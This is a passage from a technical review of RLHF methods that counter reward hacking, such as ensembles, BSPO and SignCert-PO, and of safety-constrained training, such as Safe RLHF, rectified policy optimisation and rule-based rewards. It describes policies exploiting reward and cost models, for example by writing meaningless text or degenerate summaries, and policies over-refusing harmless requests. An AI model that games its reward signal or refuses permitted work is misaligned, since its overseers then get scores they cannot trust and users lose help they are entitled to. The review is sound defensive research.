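
The plain mean was the strongest ensemble, and it beat the four-expert version of UMM-RM. So UMM-RM roughly matches an ensemble of four in a quarter of the scoring time, which is useful, but it isn't a better defence against reward hacking. Its gold score still fell somewhat after peaking. When Fu and Xue used six active experts and skipped the merge, the score kept rising, so merging may discard something valuable.

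These reward models were also weak. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the single reward model picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the best version of UMM-RM picked it 57.6% of the time. Larger reward models might make fewer errors for the experts to correct.

### Penalising words the reward model has not seen

Dai and colleagues base behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) on the observation that reward models fail mostly on unfamiliar answers. They measure familiarity directly instead of inferring it from disagreement within an ensemble.

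Dai and colleagues' reward model keeps the language model's original last layer next to the head that gives the score. It learns from the preference data both to score answers and to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). This prediction gives a probability β for any token the policy might write, given the text so far. If β is very low, the preference data contained nothing like that token in that place, and they call the token unsupported.

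The penalty acts through the value function, which PPO normally trains towards what actually happened. BSPO changes its training target:

> target value after a word = the usual estimate if β > 0.0001, and −15 otherwise

The number −15 is lower than any score the reward model gives, so an unsupported word counts as the worst choice however highly the reward model scores the finished answer. The values of supported words don't change, which is the main advantage over the KL and variance penalties, since these can also hold the policy back from good, familiar answers. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact value estimates, the policy improves at every step until it is the best one that uses only supported words.

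In the simulation, most of the baselines overoptimised, but under BSPO the gold reward kept rising at every reward model size tested and ended higher than under any other method. The policy trained on an ensemble with the variance penalty drifted towards the longest answers it could write, as did the policy trained on a single reward model, so the ensemble's four members evidently all rewarded longer answers.

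Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, and had GPT-4o judge the policies after 79 and 158 training steps. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
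| PPO with an ensemble, minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble largely prevented the decline that a single reward model caused, but the policy hardly improved on its starting point. BSPO beat the ensemble 56.8% of the time in a direct comparison at the end. The judge was closely related to GPT-4, which had supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback, and this may have hidden some reward hacking in all three policies.

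BSPO can also miss cases where the reward model misjudges an answer made entirely of ordinary words in ordinary places. A needless list or a confidently stated falsehood, for example, may contain no unsupported words.

### Discounting updates that could easily point the wrong way

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change what the policy learns from each score. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a successor to PPO called GRPO, which does without a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, usually eight here, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average:

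> Aⱼ = rⱼ − average score of the group

Aⱼ is the advantage of answer j. Training makes the answer more likely if Aⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ono and colleagues argue that much reward hacking comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which cause training to reinforce answers it should have suppressed.

They therefore ask how much the reward model's head would have to change to flip the sign. Write w for the head's weights, hⱼ for the features of answer j and h̄ for the group's average features. The advantage is then w·(hⱼ − h̄). If the weights shift by a vector δ, the advantage changes by δ·(hⱼ − h̄), which is at most the length of δ times the length of hⱼ − h̄. The smallest shift that can flip the sign is therefore

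> Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

A small Δⱼ means that a slightly different reward model could have reversed the sign of the answer's advantage. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which moves it towards zero, and possibly past it, by ε·‖hⱼ − h̄‖. For example, if ε = 0.2 and two answers' features both lie at a distance of 2 from the average, an advantage of 1.0 shrinks to 0.6, while an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.3, so training now makes that second answer less likely. The method sets ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch changes sign. That share was 40% in the setting that worked best for the smallest models.

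In effect, the method optimizes for the worst case among all heads within a distance ε of the real one. This resembles taking the minimum over an ensemble of heads on a shared transformer, but does not require training multiple heads.

Ono and colleagues tested it on policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ensemble baseline had three reward models and a penalty on disagreement. The researchers made its members smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. They also ran BSPO and AdvPO, which penalises uncertainty estimated from one reward model's features and its training data. Win rates are against human-written summaries for TL;DR and against the dataset's reference answers for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions:

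| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
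| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns. With the largest summarisation model, it beat the undefended method by little more than a point. Its big win was with the smallest summarisation model, where a judge from an unrelated model family gave every method a lower score but ranked them in the same order.

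The gains also depend on how poor the reward model is. When the smallest reward model was trained on five times as many comparisons, the undefended policy rose from 21.0% to 63.3%, more than SignCert-PO had achieved with the original data. SignCert-PO's best result with the larger dataset was 68.0%. With twenty times as many comparisons, the undefended policy did better than SignCert-PO at any setting. Stopping early would also have helped, though a developer without a gold model would have to guess when to stop. In the original runs, the undefended policy peaked at 55.8% before collapsing, compared with a best of 62.1% for SignCert-PO.

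Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO reduces the weight most for answers that the reward model scored near the group average. With the smallest model, using only the size of the advantage and ignoring the distance between features already gave a win rate of 54.3%. An answer that the reward model confidently overrates has a large advantage and keeps most of its weight, so the method shares the main weakness of ensembles.

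### Changing what the reward model learns

A confident error has to be corrected in the reward model itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward score from many factors that can only add to it. Training pushes most of these factors to zero, both for each answer and for the model as a whole, to make it harder for superficial features to affect the score.

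They tried the idea on a test set in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.49 with an ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2B and 0.12 with theirs.

Duan and colleagues also tested the accuracy of an ensemble. After training on 40,000 comparisons, a single reward model picked the preferred answer 68.8% of the time, the ensemble 69.9% and the new model 74.2%. Training the single model on ten times as much data raised its accuracy to 72.1%, so the ensemble gained about a third as much as the extra data did. These figures measure accuracy on existing answers, and the policy training did not include the ensemble.

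### Whether an ensemble is still worth using

Ensembles do badly in the head-to-head comparisons, but every comparison comes from researchers presenting a rival method, who naturally spend more effort tuning their own. This can matter a lot, as the results for BSPO show. It beat every other method in Dai and colleagues' experiments, but lost to the undefended method in two of the four summarisation columns in Ono and colleagues' experiments. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO, so they had to write their own version.

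The ensemble's score of 6.1% is especially suspect. It is lower than the starting policy's, and one of the resulting summaries consists largely of the word "help". The small size of the ensemble's members does not explain the low score, because three full-size members did no better, at 5.9%. Ono and colleagues say they chose every method's settings by its final win rate. They list the values they tried for BSPO, AdvPO and their own method, but not for the ensemble's disagreement penalty. On AlpacaFarm, the same kind of ensemble did better than a single reward model in both columns, as it had for Coste and colleagues.

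Still, the results that don't depend on a badly tuned baseline support the same conclusion. In the test that GPT-4o judged, the ensemble held off the policy's decline but didn't improve it much. UMM-RM did about as well as four models while running only one. No study here found that separate full-size reward models beat a cheaper ensemble by a clear margin.

So a stack of separate reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network is no longer a competitive use of computing power. Extra heads add almost no computation, and WARM adds none at scoring time, so even a modest gain justifies them. They can also be combined with methods that act during policy training. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with a reward model retrained on the policy's new answers, which raised the win rate from 60.0% to 62.3%. With retraining alone, the undefended method reached 57.6%. A developer could also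 run SignCert-PO on a WARM reward model, though nobody in these studies tried it.

The policies in all these comparisons had at most 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the judges were other models. The literature lacks a comparison by a group with no method of its own to promote, with equal tuning for each defence and human judges for the final evaluation.

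## Safe RLHF: harm as a constraint with its own model

An ensemble can't supply a goal, such as avoiding harm, that its members' labels left out. Developers can collect labels about harm, but they must then decide how much harm should count against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) sets a limit on the policy's harm. It trains a separate cost model to score harm and adjusts the weight on that score during training.

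### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One answer is thorough and well organised, and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. A labeller who can only mark one answer as better has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different labellers will weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues had labellers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. A risk of any one kind made the answer unsafe. The labellers then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In the serial killer example, the thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

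The labellers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall ranking. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall rankings. So separate questions give more consistent labels, although labellers still disagreed about safety about a third of the time.

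Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary RLHF on the overall rankings. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model has the same size, 7 billion parameters, and gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A limit on harm needs an absolute scale, which comparisons alone can't provide, so the safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point. With s = +1 for an unsafe answer and s = −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

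> loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s_worse · C(worse)) − log σ(s_better · C(better))

where C is the cost and "worse" means more harmful. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, as if labellers had also compared each answer with an imaginary borderline answer of cost 0. An unsafe answer adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gives it a cost of 2, and 2.13 if the model gives it −2.

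The comparisons are still useful because the model learns from them which of two unsafe answers is worse. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less.

On test data, the first cost model correctly classified 95.62% of answers as harmful or safe by the sign of their score, but it ranked only 74.47% of pairs as the labellers had. The cost models from later rounds of training classified about 85% of answers correctly, perhaps because the newer policies wrote fewer obviously harmful answers.

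### A weight that follows the average cost

Ideally, the policy would earn as much reward as possible while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a policy might write, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

> maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ limit

They set the limit to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. To enforce it they used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint. It folds the limit into the score, so that the policy trains on

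> R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y)

with a weight λ that changes as training goes on:

> log λ (new) = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

The average cost is a moving average over recent answers, and α sets how fast λ adjusts. While the average is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. Once the average falls below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness gets more weight in training. The first round started with λ = 1 and α = 0.01. With those values, an average cost 5 points over the limit would raise λ to about 1.05 in one update. Training also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a large λ doesn't make the policy's updates larger.

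Because λ and the policy are each updated in response to the other, they can oscillate without converging. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game. One player changes x to raise the product x·y, while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take small gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step. The average of their positions over all steps can still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the last policy rather than an average.

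To damp the oscillation, Li and colleagues update λ with an estimate of the next gradient, calculated as twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave better reward and safety scores than the standard update. However, they deliberately chose step sizes that made the standard update unstable, and they scored the results with the same reward and cost models they had used in training.

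### Three possible answers to one request

An invented example shows how λ affects the choice of answer. A user makes a risky request, and the policy could give a harmful answer, a safe answer that is still useful, or a refusal:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ · cost | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3λ | 3.7 | 1 | −5 |
| Safe and useful | 3 | −1 | 3 + λ | 3.1 | 4 | 6 |
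| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 + 2λ | 1.2 | 3 | 7 |

The harmful answer wins when λ is below 0.25, the refusal wins when λ is above 2, and the safe, useful answer wins in between. A high λ leads to over-refusal because the formula keeps rewarding lower costs even after an answer is safe.

A developer who fixes the weight in advance has to guess the useful range, which will differ from prompt to prompt. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies with the starting model. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the weight adjusted during training.

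This doesn't prove that a fixed weight must do worse. If λ converges, a policy trained from the start with that final value and the same KL penalty has the same optimum. The multiplier's main advantage is that it finds a suitable weight in one run, while the developer sets a limit on harm instead of choosing the weight directly.

### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that often gave harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected labels on the current policy's answers, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy with PPO. They called the resulting policies Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

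Human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 244.91 and 268.31 points.

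The gain in helpfulness suggests that the policy did more than learn to refuse. But Dai and colleagues don't report how often Beaver-v3 refused harmless requests, so it may still refuse too many of them.

The constraint also doesn't account for the whole drop from 53.08% to 2.45%. Every round added new labels on the current policy's answers, which Gao and colleagues had already suggested as a remedy for overoptimisation. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also did red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. They added the successful attacks to the training prompts and kept 10% of the red-team prompts for the evaluation, so part of the test resembled the training data. Dai and colleagues report no three-round run of ordinary RLHF with the same red-teaming and the same amount of labelling, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the constraint.

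### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it replaces a limit on every answer's cost with a limit on the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation".

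Training can even encourage it. In the three-answer example, suppose the policy gives the harmful answer with probability p and the safe, useful one otherwise. The average cost is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is within a limit of 0 if p is at most 1/4. The average reward is 3 + p, so ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under the limit gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The multiplier settles at 0.25, where these two answers have equal scores.

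With a stricter limit of −1.5, the best policy never gives the harmful answer, but it refuses half the time. It refuses because the safe, useful answer has a cost of −1 and only refusals can bring the average down to the limit.

Peng and colleagues looked for the effect in real training. They picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average harm, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little progress on these prompts. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers were still unsafe, compared with only a few under Peng and colleagues' own method. These results are averages over five runs.

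### Penalising each harmful answer

Their method, rectified policy optimisation, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

> R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0)

A very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. In the three-answer example, the scores become 4 − 3λ for the harmful answer, 3 for the safe, useful one and 1 for the refusal. The harmful answer scores below the useful one when λ is above 1/3, and the refusal never scores highest. The change also removes one cause of over-refusal, although the policy may still refuse if the cost model wrongly gives a useful answer a positive cost.

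The training objective includes the reward of every answer but the cost of only the unsafe ones. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, up to a maximum the developer sets, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation that trains on helpfulness and safety comparisons one after the other. The first column of results gives the share of answers with a cost of zero or less, and the second gives the share that GPT-4o rated as safe:

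| Starting model | Method | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified policy optimisation | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% |
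| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified policy optimisation | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Rectified policy optimisation came first in every case. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness reward on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF policy in the table is Beaver-v1, so the comparison does not test rectified policy optimisation against all three rounds of Safe RLHF.

### A safety test before release

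Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. A policy can meet the limit on a sample of prompts by luck and exceed it on others. They therefore train against a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the finished policy on prompts they held back, using an upper bound on its true average cost:

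> upper bound = average cost + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no policy, and the developer can keep using the old policy.

For example, suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is 0 and the developer wants 90% confidence, for which t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts the bound is −0.30 and the policy passes, but with 400 the bound is 0.14 and it fails, because the sample is too small to establish with 90% confidence that the true average cost is below the limit.

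In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned a policy that broke the limit. Chittepu and colleagues had allowed a failure rate of up to 10%, and at that rate the chance of 30 trials without a failure is only about 4%. They also tested five limits from 0 down to −12 on a 3-billion-parameter model, with one run each. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

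The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Adding the standard deviation discourages such a wide spread of costs during training, but the final test divides it by √m, so it has almost no effect with thousands of prompts. The guarantee also assumes, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. People trying to get around a model's safety training will send different kinds.

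The limit itself is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. A cost below 0 in their experiments therefore need not mean that a labeller would call the answer safe. Their test can establish with high confidence that the average cost is below a certain number, but that number is only weakly linked to actual harm.

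### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the moving multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

> E[R(x, y)] − λ · max(E[C(x, y)] − limit, 0)

with λ fixed, at 20 in the main experiments. The penalty applies only while the average cost of a batch is above the limit, unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried, which always applied. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 10, for instance, a λ of 20 keeps the excess below 0.5.

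Someone still has to choose λ. When λ was 30, all the answers stayed in the safe region, but many became less helpful. When it varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training) remained unsafe.

The formula resembles rectified policy optimisation, but it takes the average before cutting off negative values, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. In the three-answer example, the best policy with λ = 20 gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time, as under Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues accept this because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle. Their cost scores lie between 0 and 1, which at least restricts how much one very safe answer can offset.

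They also replaced the cost model with one trained only on safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 examples that include many harmless answers containing alarming words. They argue that training on comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero, into the unsafe range, merely because other safe answers are safer. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and labellers always rank a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and with that ratio the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1.

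The argument doesn't fit Dai and colleagues' loss, which counts an answer's label once for every pair that includes the answer. Labels and comparisons then carry equal weight, and the same calculation gives the second answer a cost of −0.45, which is safe.

The experimental evidence for CS-RLHF is stronger. Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination of cost model and penalty, and human evaluators judged the answers. They used their own prompts and JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts in ten categories of harm. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, also judged the JailbreakBench answers:

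| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe by WildGuard, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Together, the two changes cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 43.0% to 8.5%. The new cost model alone helped somewhat more than the new penalty alone. Evaluators rated 85.5% of the policy's answers both safe and helpful, compared with 47.0% for Safe RLHF, so it wasn't avoiding harm by refusing everything. But its advantage was modest in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, where people preferred CS-RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

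The new cost model may owe part of its success to its starting point, a Llama 2 chat model that had already had safety training. Pandit and colleagues may also have used the old cost model incorrectly. They report that it rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues found 90.58% of such answers safe with a Safe RLHF cost model. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams read the scores on different scales. If so, Safe RLHF may have been a weaker baseline here than it should have been.

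### Whether policies exploit the cost model

A policy can exploit errors in a cost model just as it can exploit errors in a reward model. A direct test would follow the overoptimisation experiments of 2022, training a policy increasingly hard against the cost model while tracking harm with a separate measure. None of these five papers reports such a test, though they contain some indirect evidence.

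Peng and colleagues mention that they had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to keep the policy from writing meaningless text that the two models might score well. In their Alpaca-7B results, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, by 90.58% to 80.72%, but GPT-4o rated SACPO safer, by 59.50% to 51.16%. This reversal is suspicious because Safe RLHF, unlike SACPO, trains its policy against the cost model's scores, and a policy that exploited the cost model would produce this pattern.

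The judges' disagreement could have explanations other than reward hacking. The cost model judged answers to test prompts from its own dataset, while most of GPT-4o's prompts came from other collections, on which the Safe RLHF policy may have been less reliable. GPT-4o was also the stricter judge before any training. With the Llama model, both judges preferred Safe RLHF to SACPO.

Red-teaming of Beaver-v1 found another possible sign. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the policy refused, discussed suitable knives and guns, and then refused again. A policy might learn to answer like this if the wording of a refusal lowered the cost model's score too much. But Dai and colleagues don't report the score for this answer, and they regard such mixtures as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. Beaver-v3 refused the same request without describing any weapons.

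Pandit and colleagues had people check 1,000 answers from each policy. Their cost model passed 898 answers from the CS-RLHF policy, which had trained against it, and people judged 56 of those (6.2%) harmful. It passed 786 answers from the Safe RLHF policy, which had trained against a different cost model, and people judged 72 of those (9.2%) harmful. If the CS-RLHF policy had heavily exploited the cost model, its percentage should have been the higher one. But that policy probably wrote fewer harmful answers overall, which left fewer for the cost model to pass by mistake. A fairer test would compare the share of each policy's harmful answers that the cost model passed, which the paper doesn't report.

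The best evidence against severe exploitation is the 2.45% in the original experiment, because that figure came from human judgments. Dai et al. also retrained the cost model each round on labels for the policy's latest answers, so they could correct mistakes the policy had begun to exploit. Peng et al. and Li et al. trained their policies against the released first-round cost model without updating it. Enforcing the constraint more strictly with a fixed cost model gives the policy more incentive to exploit that model's mistakes. All five papers use a single cost model at a time, so they don't show whether an ensemble would catch errors that one model misses.

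## Rule-based safety rewards at OpenAI

A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF learns about harm from labelled answers, so a developer who changes the safety policy may have to collect new labels. Rule-based rewards instead express the policy as short written statements, which another language model checks against every answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

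OpenAI developed rule-based safety rewards partly because human labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. When ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some of its labellers favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

### Sparrow, the forerunner

DeepMind had already trained a chatbot to follow written rules in 2022, but people judged whether it followed them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes the chatbot, Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model with 23 rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." The researchers showed each participant one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, then mark whether it had.

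A rule model trained on these judgements estimated the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. Sparrow's training reward was the sum of a preference score and the average score over all the rules, each rescaled to a similar range, plus small terms for valid and concise answers. In the final test, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

Specific rules worked better than a general ban on harm. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than when they judged whether a dialogue was harmful in general (0.37). A model trained on specific rules also detected violations better with half the training dialogues than a general safety classifier did with all of them.

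Sparrow still needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. It also averaged the rule scores with equal weights, so before rescaling, one clear violation among 23 rules lowered the average by only about 0.04, whether the chatbot threatened someone or claimed to have opinions. Mu and colleagues replaced the human judgements with a language model's and fitted a separate weight for each part of the score.

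### Propositions, rules and the grader

OpenAI's method first sorts requests by the kind of answer they should get. Requests for criminal advice or hate speech should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. People who want to harm themselves should get a soft refusal that acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. All other requests should get a normal answer, including harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to steal a base in baseball.

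The smallest unit of the reward is a proposition, a true-or-false statement about an answer. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of them, including "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply", "is judgmental" and "contains disallowed content". They had noticed that language models are more accurate when judging narrow statements like these than when rating an answer against a long policy.

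Rules then rank combinations of propositions. For a hard refusal, the ideal answer apologises, declines and adds nothing else. A refusal that cites a safety policy is acceptable but flawed, one that scolds the user is unacceptable, and an answer that supplies the forbidden material ranks last. Another class covers answers that make no sense as a reply.

The grader is a language model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, since this version was more precise at spotting disallowed content. It reads the request, the answer and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no to one proposition. Its probability of "yes" becomes a feature, written φ. The probabilities of the five classes serve as further features, which makes 20 in all for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for a normal answer. The total reward is

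> R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, and the weights w set how much each feature counts.

### One request through the whole calculation

Suppose a user asks for working malware, which calls for a hard refusal. The scores below are invented, and the example uses only four propositions and three classes for brevity. The weights are ones Mu and colleagues tried by hand: 1 for the ideal class, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed.

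The policy's first answer is a short apology and refusal. The grader gives a probability of 0.98 that it apologises, 0.97 that it declines, 0.02 that it is judgmental and 0.01 that it contains disallowed content. An ideal answer needs the first two propositions to be true and the others false, so its class gets 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.92. The unacceptable class gets 0.02 and the disallowed class 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.95, gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule-based part of the reward is then

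> 1 × 0.97 − 1/3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.95

The same steps give the scores for a refusal that scolds the user and for an answer that supplies the malware:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Ideal | Unacceptable | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Total | Total with weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 4.97 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
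| Malware | 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 1.51 | −2.43 |

With the original weights, the malware has the highest total. The grader classified all three answers correctly, but the helpfulness score outweighs the rules. Multiplying the weights by 5 puts the answers in the right order.

OpenAI finds suitable weights by fitting them to synthetic comparisons. For each request, a language model writes four answers to order. For a hard refusal, these are one ideal refusal, two with random flaws and one with the forbidden content. The rules determine which of any two should rank higher, and the fit minimises the average of

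> loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the other. With the original weights, the short refusal scores 0.36 lower than the malware, so that pair has a loss of 1.36. With the larger weights, every pair has a loss of zero, so raising the weights further would not reduce the loss. The real procedure adjusts each weight separately and keeps the helpfulness model fixed. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests of each type are enough.

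Mu and colleagues tested the hand-set weights in real training. With the original hand-set weights, the policy wrote hard refusals in the ideal style 2.9% of the time. The rate was 67.5% with weights ten times as large and 76.7% with fitted weights. The hand-set weights also led to more over-refusal than the fitted weights.

### How accurate the grader is

The method used 6,700 safety-relevant conversations, selected with help from an automatic moderation model. The researchers added the only new human labels themselves, for 518 synthetic answers. They used these to improve the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on other answers may be a little lower than the figures below.

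| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The largest grader was about the size of GPT-4. It was right 96.9% of the time about disallowed content but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request.

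A grader can be useful even when many of its yes-or-no answers are wrong, because the fitted reward uses its probabilities. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in only 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals, but in 32.7% for requests that should get a normal answer. The largest grader cut these rates to 0.3% and 1.5%. Accordingly, policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

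### Results against human safety data

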